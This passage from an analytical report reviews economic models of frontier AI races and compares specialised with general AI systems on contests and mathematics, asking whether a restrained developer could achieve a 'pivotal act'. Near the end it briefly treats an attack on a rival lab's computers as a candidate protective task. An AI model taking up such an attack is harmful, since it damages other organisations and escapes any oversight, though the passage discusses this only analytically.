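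The limit of *D*/*e* applies to a leader that is trying to win. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a leader that visibly commits to complete safety whatever happens, but the outcome follows from their rules. With a gap of 0.2, the follower wins and can do so with safety just below 0.8, so the risk falls from 80% to about 20%. But the leader loses, which is no use to a developer that planned to carry out a pivotal act. The lower risk also depends on the follower believing the commitment and seeing the danger for itself. If there are two followers at about the same level, they will race each other and may cancel the whole reduction in risk.

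### What slower research costs in months

The gap in that model has no unit of time, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in months. Three labs start level at the beginning of a "takeoff period", which runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed share of its compute (its chips and data centres) into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers.

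With Gan's numbers, the equation for a lab's arrival date is:

*2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)*

Here *T* is the length of the takeoff period in months and *x* is the percentage of compute used for capability research. When *x* is 50%, the square root is 1 and *T* is 18. When *x* is 25%, the square root is 1.41, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. Since 2 to the power of 1.84 is 3.59, *T* is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months.

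Halving research compute therefore adds about four months, far less than the 18 one might expect. One reason is that Gan assumes four times the research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so a cut in compute slows progress less than proportionally. The other is that total compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab does its later work with more of it.

This result is fairly encouraging for a restrained developer. It could move half its research compute to something else and finish only four months later. If the other two labs continued at full speed, its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to 27%.

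But a four-month lead at the start would not make up for the slower research. Progress in the model accelerates so much that a full-speed lab spends 15 of its 18 months on the first half of the capability scale. An early gap of several months therefore shrinks to a much shorter one by the end. Suppose one lab enters the takeoff period early, while every lab's compute grows on the same calendar. By the same equation, it needs a head start of about two years to halve its research throughout and still finish at the same time as a full-speed rival.

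### Why competing labs go so fast

Gan mainly asks why labs don't slow down when a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding it up over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Another month of delay gives safety researchers more time and usually lowers the cumulative hazard. Gan calculates how large that reduction must be before a lab will accept the extra month, and calls this the lab's hurdle.

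If one rule bound all the labs, a month's delay would cost them only the usual discount for getting money later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing lab that delays also loses ground in the contest for the prize, which adds 2.5% under Gan's numbers, for a total of 2.75%. A catastrophe would hit all three labs equally, so each bears only a third of the loss its own speed threatens. To persuade a lab to delay, the reduction in hazard therefore has to be three times the 2.75%, or about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, the shared hazard for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

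The hurdle for a racing lab is thus 33 times as high as under a common rule. Racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule for them, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The contest and the shared hazard reinforce each other. Without the contest, labs would put 0.33% of their compute into capability research. If each lab counted the full hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, it would put in 3.1%.

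Gan used the 18 months as an input to the model, which produced the 69 months. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figure Gan used to set how quickly safety research pays off is also a judgment. Gan assumed the growth of compute, the discount rate, the division of compute and the size of the prize, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs would choose to put 50% into research. The 7.5 points are therefore the part of the racing labs' speed that the other two forces don't explain, and aren't based on observations of how heavily labs weigh the prize.

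The results depend heavily on the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab's hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The rule then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The halt under the rule is nearly total partly because the model counts few losses from delay. It leaves out the labs' revenue from customers and the public's benefits from better AI. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the risk is 47%. Racing labs remain faster than coordinated ones in all these cases, but the number of months is only illustrative.

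### What one lab achieves alone

Gan also works out what happens if one lab holds back and the other two respond in their own interests. All three labs start from 50% research and a 75% risk.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

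In the first row, one lab almost stops, which achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. By the arrival equation, its rivals finish after about 20 months, while it would need 69, so it has no chance of acting first.

Even that benefit comes mostly from the one lab's own slowdown rather than its rivals' response. Gan assigns a third of the industry's hazard to each lab, so when one lab almost stops, nearly a third of the hazard disappears. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only the last four points. If the danger came entirely from whichever lab was furthest ahead, one lab's restraint would make no difference unless the others slowed down in response.

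When one developer holds back, its rivals might speed up. Gan finds that in a close race between three labs, rivals slow down in response to a small amount of restraint if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one lab.

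A careful developer that enters the race as an extra competitor may make matters worse. In Gan's model, two labs each put 11% of their compute into research, and the takeoff period lasts almost 28 months. It lasts 18 months with three labs and less than 15 with four. For these figures, Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given research share fixed as labs are added. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may do less research each, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed.

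MIRI wanted a careful project to keep its results private, but Gan finds an advantage in the opposite policy if every lab adopts it. If all labs published all their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. A lab that published alone would lose its lead, so this doesn't refute MIRI's advice for a single developer. In practice, labs would also publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could read what they published. Safety audits can't replace publication in Gan's model, because each lab would still have just as much to gain from speed. Gan therefore expects that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race.

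### When a leader gains by waiting

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, so each can respond to the other. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and of institutions, rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits.

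In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can be rational for the leader to pause even though its rival keeps racing. Once the rival catches up, both firms advance only as fast as safety does, which the paper calls pacing. The leader gives up its lead so that its rival will hold back too. But a developer planning a pivotal act needs to keep its lead until it has acted.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the hazard. Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. A firm that races instead of pacing gains 1 − *g* of extra capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is below this amount, racing forever is worth more to each firm than pacing forever, and either firm can secure the racing payoff whatever the other does. Two firms with equal capability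 then have no reason to keep pacing.

At the other extreme, the leader faces a rival that will race whatever happens. Racing adds (1 − *g*)α to the leader's profit growth. If the hazard is higher than that, the leader does better to slow down for a while, even if the rival doesn't. Between the two levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

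In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two levels are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9, which is between them. Two evenly matched firms would each get 0.40 times their current profits from pacing forever and 0.34 times from racing forever. If one firm has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it could have had by racing from the beginning. Even this small difference is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival not to slow down in response.

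Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm then gains less extra capability by racing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two levels fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, pacing would be ruled out when *g* is 0.5 but worthwhile when *g* is 0.8. A careful developer might therefore restrain its rivals more by publishing safety research than by slowing its own system.

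The firms in this model agree on how great the danger is, and care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A restrained developer probably thinks the danger is greater than its rivals do and cares about more than money, so it would accept a pause that they would refuse. But its rivals act on their own estimate of the danger, and if that estimate is low, they will race regardless of what the restrained developer believes.

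### Restraint that rivals cannot see

Pacing works because a firm that breaks the arrangement provokes its rival into racing. If firms can hide their progress, the rival responds late. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a new system only when its maker deploys it, a fixed time after developing it. A firm can race in secret during that delay, and it keeps the lead it gains even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

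With the profit figures from the previous example and a constant hazard, the formula gives the longest delay under which pacing can last. This limit is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.6 units at a hazard of 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing lasts whatever the delay, because the firms are too afraid to race even in secret. At intermediate hazards, where a bargain is possible but fragile, independent evaluators inside the labs could help by shortening the delay.

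*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. With better monitoring they eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second. Trust also matters, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is of a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can do harm, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

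Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps. The results differ because of what the teams learn and when. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close the competition is, choose their precautions once, and can't respond to what the others chose. In the later models, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down while they can still respond. A restrained developer would therefore want to reveal its pace without revealing its methods or how narrow its lead is. A wholly secret project protects its lead but can't reassure its rivals that it has slowed down.

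### Whether a worse catastrophe makes anyone stop

It seems natural that people would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two developers are close to deploying AGI, and whichever deploys first takes most or all of the benefit. If the system is misaligned, both are ruined. When the winner takes everything, a developer compares these payoffs:

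- Deploy first: *chance of success × value of AGI − chance of failure × cost of ruin − cost of deploying*
- Let the rival deploy: *− chance of failure × cost of ruin*

A developer suffers the same loss from ruin whether it or its rival deploys first, so that loss cancels out when it compares the two options. Suppose deployment costs 1 and has an even chance of success, and each side loses 10 if it fails. The developer prefers to go first if AGI is worth more than 2, although deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each side would instead lose 100, the lower value is still 2, but the upper one rises to 102.

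Tan also describes a trap for a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it gives itself a 60% chance of success and its rival 50%. Going first then reduces the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 if ruin counts as a loss of 10. The developer would therefore deploy even a system that had no other value to it. The more it fears a catastrophe, the sooner it acts. A restrained developer is very likely to think it is the safer one. If it is right, and its rival is about to deploy, going first does make the world safer. But if both developers believe they are the safer one, both hurry, and neither does the safety research that waiting would have allowed.

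Tan proposes changing the payoffs, for instance by making the winner share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize would remove the pressure to deploy too early.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two states developing superintelligence. Each state either races, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and makes its system completely safe. A state that pauses gives up capability but may still win. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be any multiple of that.

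In one modeled case, the loser of the race gets nothing and the more capable state usually wins. One state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 it would give up by being completely safe. If both states race, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time. If it pauses while the other races, it still wins 62% of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to less than 6%. When losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner does better to pause whatever the other state does, while the laggard does better to race.

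Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". If the model's penalty for losing control rises above about 3.6, the laggard pauses as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for the laggard's behaviour in Subversion. Human players who were behind in a simplified AI race tended more towards unsafe development.

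Restraint is harder when neither state is ahead. With the same settings, each will pause while the other races only if the harm from losing control exceeds about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause too, and below 1.6 both race. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure themselves, based on surveys in which AI researchers' answers varied widely.

The two models differ mainly in what happens when a developer waits. In Tan's comparison, its rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of ruin, so waiting protects nobody. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses may still win, in which case there is no catastrophe, and its rival may also pause. Tan's result therefore applies to the last moments of a race that nobody can call off, and is little evidence of whether developers have to get into that position. In some economic models, firms do race to a bad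 outcome from an earlier stage. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms compete to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

The moratorium model is the most favourable of these to a restrained developer, because a frontrunner can give up speed for safety and still have the better chance of winning. This holds only if its lead is larger than the speed it gives up. With a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.2, a frontrunner that paused while its rival raced would win only 38% of the time.

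### What the models leave out

In almost all of these models, restraint means taking more precautions, doing less research or stopping. The developers are all trying to build the same kind of system, and in none of the models can a developer choose a narrower one that needs less capability. Tan mentions that experts consider narrow AI safer, but models only AGI. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option between racing and pausing, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety, but it still leads to the same superintelligence.

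The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the easiest to extend. Suppose the restrained developer's task needs *m* less capability than its rival's system does, and keeping the system limited sets the developer back by *l*. Its effective lead is then *D* + *m* − *l*, so limiting the system helps with the race only if *m* is larger than *l*. The developer can maintain safety of (*D* + *m* − *l*)/*e*. With the original gap of 0.2 and full enmity, *m* = 0.3 and *l* = 0.1 would raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4 and reduce the risk from 80% to 60%. If the task needed no less capability (*m* = 0), the same limits would reduce its safety to 0.1 and raise the risk to 90%.

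This extension also keeps the 2013 model's assumption that the first successful AI ends the race, which is what a pivotal act is supposed to do. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, getting ahead brings profit but no power to stop anyone else. These models therefore show how restraint affects a race that continues, but not what a successful pivotal act would be worth.

The models also can't give the required lead in months. In Gan's model the labs start level, and the other models measure leads in units of capability or safety that nobody has converted into time. Nor do they give values for *m* or *l*, which depend on how well specialised systems perform against general ones and on how much is lost by limiting them.

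## The bitter lesson and the record of specialised against general systems

AI researchers have compared narrow and broad approaches for decades, and "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, has become the usual summary of the results. Advocates of ever larger general models often cite it, but most of its evidence comes from systems that could each do only one task.

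### What Sutton claims

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. With a fixed amount of computation, a researcher can improve a program only by adding human knowledge of the problem. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

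In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search instead. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Go programs also learned by playing against themselves, so more computation made them better at estimating which positions were winning.

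In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Teams that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to teams with statistical methods, which relied less on such knowledge and did much more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks keep only a few built-in assumptions, for instance that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, and they perform much better.

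Sutton draws four observations from this history:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

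A restrained developer, though, has to win only once, and over months. Sutton accepts that building in knowledge of the problem works over short periods, so his essay isn't a prediction that the developer would lose.

### A general method is not a general model

The winners in Sutton's chess and Go cases were specialised systems, and only their method was general. The 1997 machine used special hardware and software for chess and could not recognise speech. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, also reads it as a warning about building expert knowledge of a domain into AI.

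In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people have nevertheless used the essay to justify scaling up large language models. That justification also assumes that one general model will beat a collection of models each trained for one job. A restrained developer can fully accept that computation beats hand-built knowledge and still spend all of its computation on a single domain. It is at a disadvantage only if a single general model also beats the specialised ones.

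AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, with no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced it, reports that AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, evaluated 70 million. AlphaZero was still the stronger player, because its trained network picked out the positions worth examining. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero also slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go alone, even without using the symmetries of the Go board.

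*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a system could be "general *and* strong". Its design and training procedure were general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, and the chess network couldn't play Go. AlphaZero was in effect three specialised systems made by one method. Its results are good evidence that computation beats hand-built knowledge, but they don't show that one model would have done better than three.

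Patel raised the same issue about MuZero, a later DeepMind program. The philosopher Toby Ord had described MuZero to Patel as a general framework for training specialised intelligences. Sutton replied that the idea was completely general, and that DeepMind hadn't aimed to make one agent for all the games.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton isn't sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but training them to imitate what people have written also builds in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models, which would be another example of the lesson.

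Sutton is also sceptical about transfer, where training on one thing improves performance on another. The case for one general model depends on transfer, because without it, teaching a model chemistry doesn't make it better at programming, and the developer could just as well train two models. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," Sutton told Patel. Sutton thinks that when current systems do generalise well, it is because researchers adjusted them until they did.

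Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody really knows what the models have already seen. Earlier in the interview, he had said that mathematics differs from learning about the physical world because it is more like ordinary planning.

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have weakened one of these answers, since a model can't have seen a proof that nobody had found. They don't affect Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world, which matters for any protective task that involves building things. Sutton described the bitter lesson as an observation about seventy years of research, not a law, and said it needn't apply to the next seventy.

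### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students, with six hard programming problems worth 600 points in total. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its systems. The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, was a copy of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming for the 2024 contest. The third, o3, was the next general model.

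OpenAI's researchers designed a contest strategy for o1-ioi by hand. They split each problem into its separately scored parts, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part. The researchers ran these programs on test inputs that o1-ioi had also written, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups with a formula tuned on earlier contests. They then submitted up to 50 of the best programs. They did almost none of this for o3, which received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs for it. The researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce.

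Competing live in 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human field. On the same problems and with the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 later scored 395.64, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a competition website, in which o1 earned a rating of 1673. The extra training and the hand-built strategy raised this to 2214, but o3 reached 2724 without either. During training, o3 had learned some of the same tricks, such as writing a slow, simple solution to check a fast one.

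Specialisation clearly worked for o1-ioi, and then the next general model, o3, made it obsolete in about half a year. Sutton's lesson usually takes decades to show, but the pattern is the same. However, the comparison can't show that o3 did better because it was general. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and it reported no version of o3 specialised for contests, which might have done better still. OpenAI also built o1-ioi from a general model, so it was never an alternative to building one.

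In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of specialising more cleanly by testing a small and a large general model from the chip maker NVIDIA before and after contest training. The table shows the share of IOI 2025 points that each model earned with a single attempt.

| Model | Parameters active at once | Before contest training | After contest training |
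|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | 3 billion | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 55 billion | 45.5% | 50.7% |

After contest training, the small model outscored the original large one, which has eighteen times as many active parameters (the numerical weights that training sets). On two other programming tests, the small model ended slightly behind the large one. The large model gained only five percentage points, partly because it was already strong and partly because it received less of the training. GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 66.0% with no contest training from Ficek and colleagues. On these figures, specialising is a good substitute for scale when a developer has little of it, but a restrained developer near the frontier should expect a smaller benefit.

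The large model's advantage also grew when the systems could work for longer. It led by about 13 points with a single attempt, and by 34 points (502 to 468) with 50 submissions per problem and feedback between rounds. A protective task would probably be long, so this favours scale.

Most of the small model's improvement came from imitating 1.2 million worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger general model. Somebody has to build the teacher before a specialist can be made this way. When Ficek and colleagues used GLM-5.2 as the teacher for the large model, the large model scored 59.4%, below GLM-5.2.

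They entered a version of that system in the 2026 contest as an unofficial participant, under the same time limits as the students. It scored 535.4, ahead of the best human's 498.27, and needed up to 760 of NVIDIA's advanced chips.

OpenAI's general GPT-5.6 did slightly better on the same problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 562 points in an ordinary coding agent, which is software that lets a model run programs and edit files. It scored all 600 points in a workflow where one session writes the solution and another reviews it. NVIDIA's system worked on the problems during the contest and GPT-5.6 worked on them afterwards, so we can't tell from the 27-point gap which is better. Other general models did much worse in the ordinary agent, including Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, which scored 400. Contest training was enough to beat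 most general models, but apparently not the best one.

### Olympiad problems and formal proofs

In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), reaching silver-medal standard. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry handled geometry. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for gold. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it reasoned for hours in ordinary language, without mathematical software, and OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning system.

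The problems differed between the two years, and OpenAI revealed little about how it trained the model or what the attempt cost. The model was described as "general-purpose", but at least some of its developers had mathematics in mind. In an interview with Scientific American, a member of OpenAI's team described a "mad dash", begun only months before the contest, to get a model that could do really well at the IMO.

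By 2026 the contest was too easy to separate the best systems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5 solved every problem when run in each of two agents. The NVIDIA model in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which was trained for Olympiad mathematics, officially scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold threshold. It was built from a much less capable model than Claude, so its lower score is only weak evidence against specialisation.

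Harder tests still separate the leading systems, and specialists do better on some of them. Lean-Eval is a set of 304 research-level theorems to prove in Lean. In the results Zhang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.6 alone proved 112. Seed-Prover, a system built for formal proofs, proved 156, and AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, proved 246. But GPT-5.6 proved 251 when Zhang and colleagues ran it in their own workflow, which adds a reviewer, a library of results already proved, and a program that checks the proofs.

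The labels "specialised" and "general" can overlap, because some specialised provers contain a general model. Aleph Prover, which solved 668 of 672 undergraduate competition problems, is a system for planning and checking proofs, paired with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2.

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested models without elaborate workflows. It took exercises from a mathematical analysis textbook and broke the worked solutions into single steps. Each model had eight tries to prove each of 280 steps in Lean, and eight tries at each of the 280 whole exercises the steps came from. Three specialised models proved 36% to 40% of the steps, while five general models proved 65% to 88%.

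The results were different on the 280 whole exercises. GPT-5.6 was far ahead with 60 solved, but DeepSeek's specialised prover solved 16 and DeepSeek's general V4 Pro, which has more than two hundred times as many parameters, solved only 14. A difference of two exercises is too small to mean anything, but matching a model that much larger is impressive for the specialist. The comparison may understate the general models' ability, because Xie and colleagues limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and general reasoning models often use many more. GLM-5.2, which solved only nine of the whole exercises, averaged about 86,000 tokens on the programming problems that Ficek and colleagues gave it.

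The workflow that raised GPT-5.6's score on Lean-Eval encodes human knowledge about how to solve problems, so Sutton would expect it to matter less with each new model. This has begun to happen on easier tests. At the 2026 IMO, the workflow helped Kimi K3 solve two more problems but added none for GPT-5.6, which had already solved all six. The AutoFyn team found that its own workflow added 11.3 points to GLM-5.2's score and 2 points to GPT-5.6's. On Lean-Eval, however, the first workflow still more than doubled GPT-5.6's score. For now, a developer with a well-designed workflow can solve some of the hardest problems that rivals with the same model can't.

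### Research mathematics in 2026

General models also produced several of the year's discoveries. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models, a new general-purpose system, had disproved this. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

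OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers subjects as far apart as sphere packing, group theory and quantum games. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* credits all ten results to a single model. Then in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

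As of 2026, a developer clearly doesn't need a mathematics-only model to reach the front of the field, though in 2024 it was reasonable to expect that major theorems would come from specialised provers like AlphaProof. These results don't show whether a mathematics-only model with the same budget would have got there sooner.

### Why generality pays

One explanation is that many skills are shared across fields. A model that has learned to check its own work in programming can do the same in mathematics, and a model that reads scientific papers well can use that skill in every science. If Sutton is right that transfer is poor, this benefit is small, but the 2026 results from models not trained specifically for mathematics suggest otherwise.

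The other explanation is that a general developer has more money to spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten domains and that customers in each will pay for one unit of training. Ten specialist companies can then spend one unit each, while a general developer serving all ten domains can spend ten. If a fifth of its training helps in every domain and it divides the rest equally, each domain benefits from 2 shared units and 0.8 of its own, or 2.8 units. The general developer is then ahead of the specialist in every domain, and it would still be ahead if the shared fraction were smaller, as long as it was above zero.

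The same calculation shows how a specialist could win. A developer with ten units and no need for customers can put all of them into one domain, where its rival has the equivalent of 2.8. DeepMind did something like this with AlphaZero, which had no obvious market. A restrained developer with a rich backer or government support could do the same, but one that depends on sales from a single domain probably couldn't.

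A general developer can also sell each model and spend the revenue on the next, so its budget may grow every year. The restrained developer's system earns nothing until it is finished, so its backers have to keep funding it.

### Where a specialist can stay ahead

Specialised systems have had their clearest successes where they could get plenty of data from the domain itself, or practise easily in a simulator, and where their performance could be clearly scored. A chess program can simulate the game perfectly from its rules, and every game ends in a result. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Weather models learn from decades of records of the whole atmosphere, and each forecast can be checked against the next day's weather.

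A checkable score alone also lets a specialised system improve very quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, lists one specialised prover that solved 73% of a standard set of problems in February 2025 and another that solved 99.6% by the end of July. The two systems used very different amounts of computation per problem, so part of the improvement comes from making more attempts.

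A clear way to score answers doesn't protect a specialist's lead, because developers of general models can train on the same scores. This is probably why general models caught up with specialised ones in programming and formal proof, where a computer can check every answer. To stay ahead, a specialist needs an advantage that a general model can't easily acquire.

Speed is one such advantage. AlphaZero judged 80,000 chess positions a second, and a large language model that spends even a tenth of a second on each can't compete at that kind of search. Another is unusual data. Air pressure measurements and the coordinates of atoms are very unlike the text that language models mostly learn from, and a network designed around them can be much smaller. Chess, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction each have at least one of these features. This is a reason to expect specialists to keep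 their place in those fields, but it doesn't show how far ahead they are of the general models of 2026.

### General models can use specialised systems

Even if specialised systems far outperform general ones, a restrained developer may not benefit, because a general rival can use specialised systems as tools. For example, a general model that can run a chess program doesn't need to play chess well itself.

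Lean is a specialised tool of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much access to tools helped on 50 undergraduate competition problems. GPT-5.6 solved 3 when it had to write out a proof directly. It solved 46 inside an ordinary coding agent, where it could run code and check intermediate results, and all 50 with the full workflow. Kimi K3 solved 1 directly, 4 with the agent and 47 with the full workflow. The stronger model solved most of the problems with the tools alone, but the weaker one also needed people to organise how it used them. Zhang and colleagues call these figures provisional, but the differences are very large.

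The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis worked in the same way. Claude found and wrote the argument. Lean can't invent proofs like that by itself, but it let people trust 17.4 million lines that nobody could read. Drexler's AI services would also combine specialised systems, but with people in charge rather than one general agent.

A restrained developer that publishes or sells its specialised system therefore gives its rivals the specialist's ability on top of their own general ones. If it keeps the system private, rivals may still be able to make their own. Ficek and colleagues used 128 chips for the main contest training of their large model, a small number for a leading AI company. A developer with only a specialist can't turn it into a general model, but turning a general model into a specialist is quick and cheap, so the general rival can wait to see which specialised systems it needs.

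The restrained developer could try the same route. It could take a general model published by someone else and train it for the protective task. This would avoid the cost of general training, but the published model would be available to everyone and somewhat behind the best. Or it could build a frontier general model first and then specialise it, as OpenAI did with o1-ioi. That would save little time, and unless the developer could reliably remove the dangerous skills, it would have a general system that it had hoped not to need.

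### Whether protective tasks suit a specialist

A restrained developer has the best chance on a task that has a clear score and takes few resources to practise, if it can outspend its rivals on that task. Some parts of proposed pivotal acts are like this. For example, an attack on a rival's computers either works or fails, and a developer can rehearse it on copies of the same software. But developing such an attack is close to ordinary programming, where general models are already very strong, and the rival could use a general model to find and repair the same flaws.

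Specialised systems are good at predicting the structure of proteins, so designing molecular machines looks more promising. But nobody has built machines like the ones Yudkowsky imagines, so there are no past designs to learn from. A simulation accurate enough to replace the laboratory might be too slow for millions of trials. Even with an excellent system for single parts, the developer might still need slow experiments to find out whether the parts work together.

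There is no simulator for persuading governments to accept a treaty, and the score comes only once, at the end. Alignment research is a mixed case. A computer can check a proof about an AI system or count how often the system misbehaves in a test. But researchers most need to know whether a new and more capable system will stay safe in untested situations, and nobody has a score for that.

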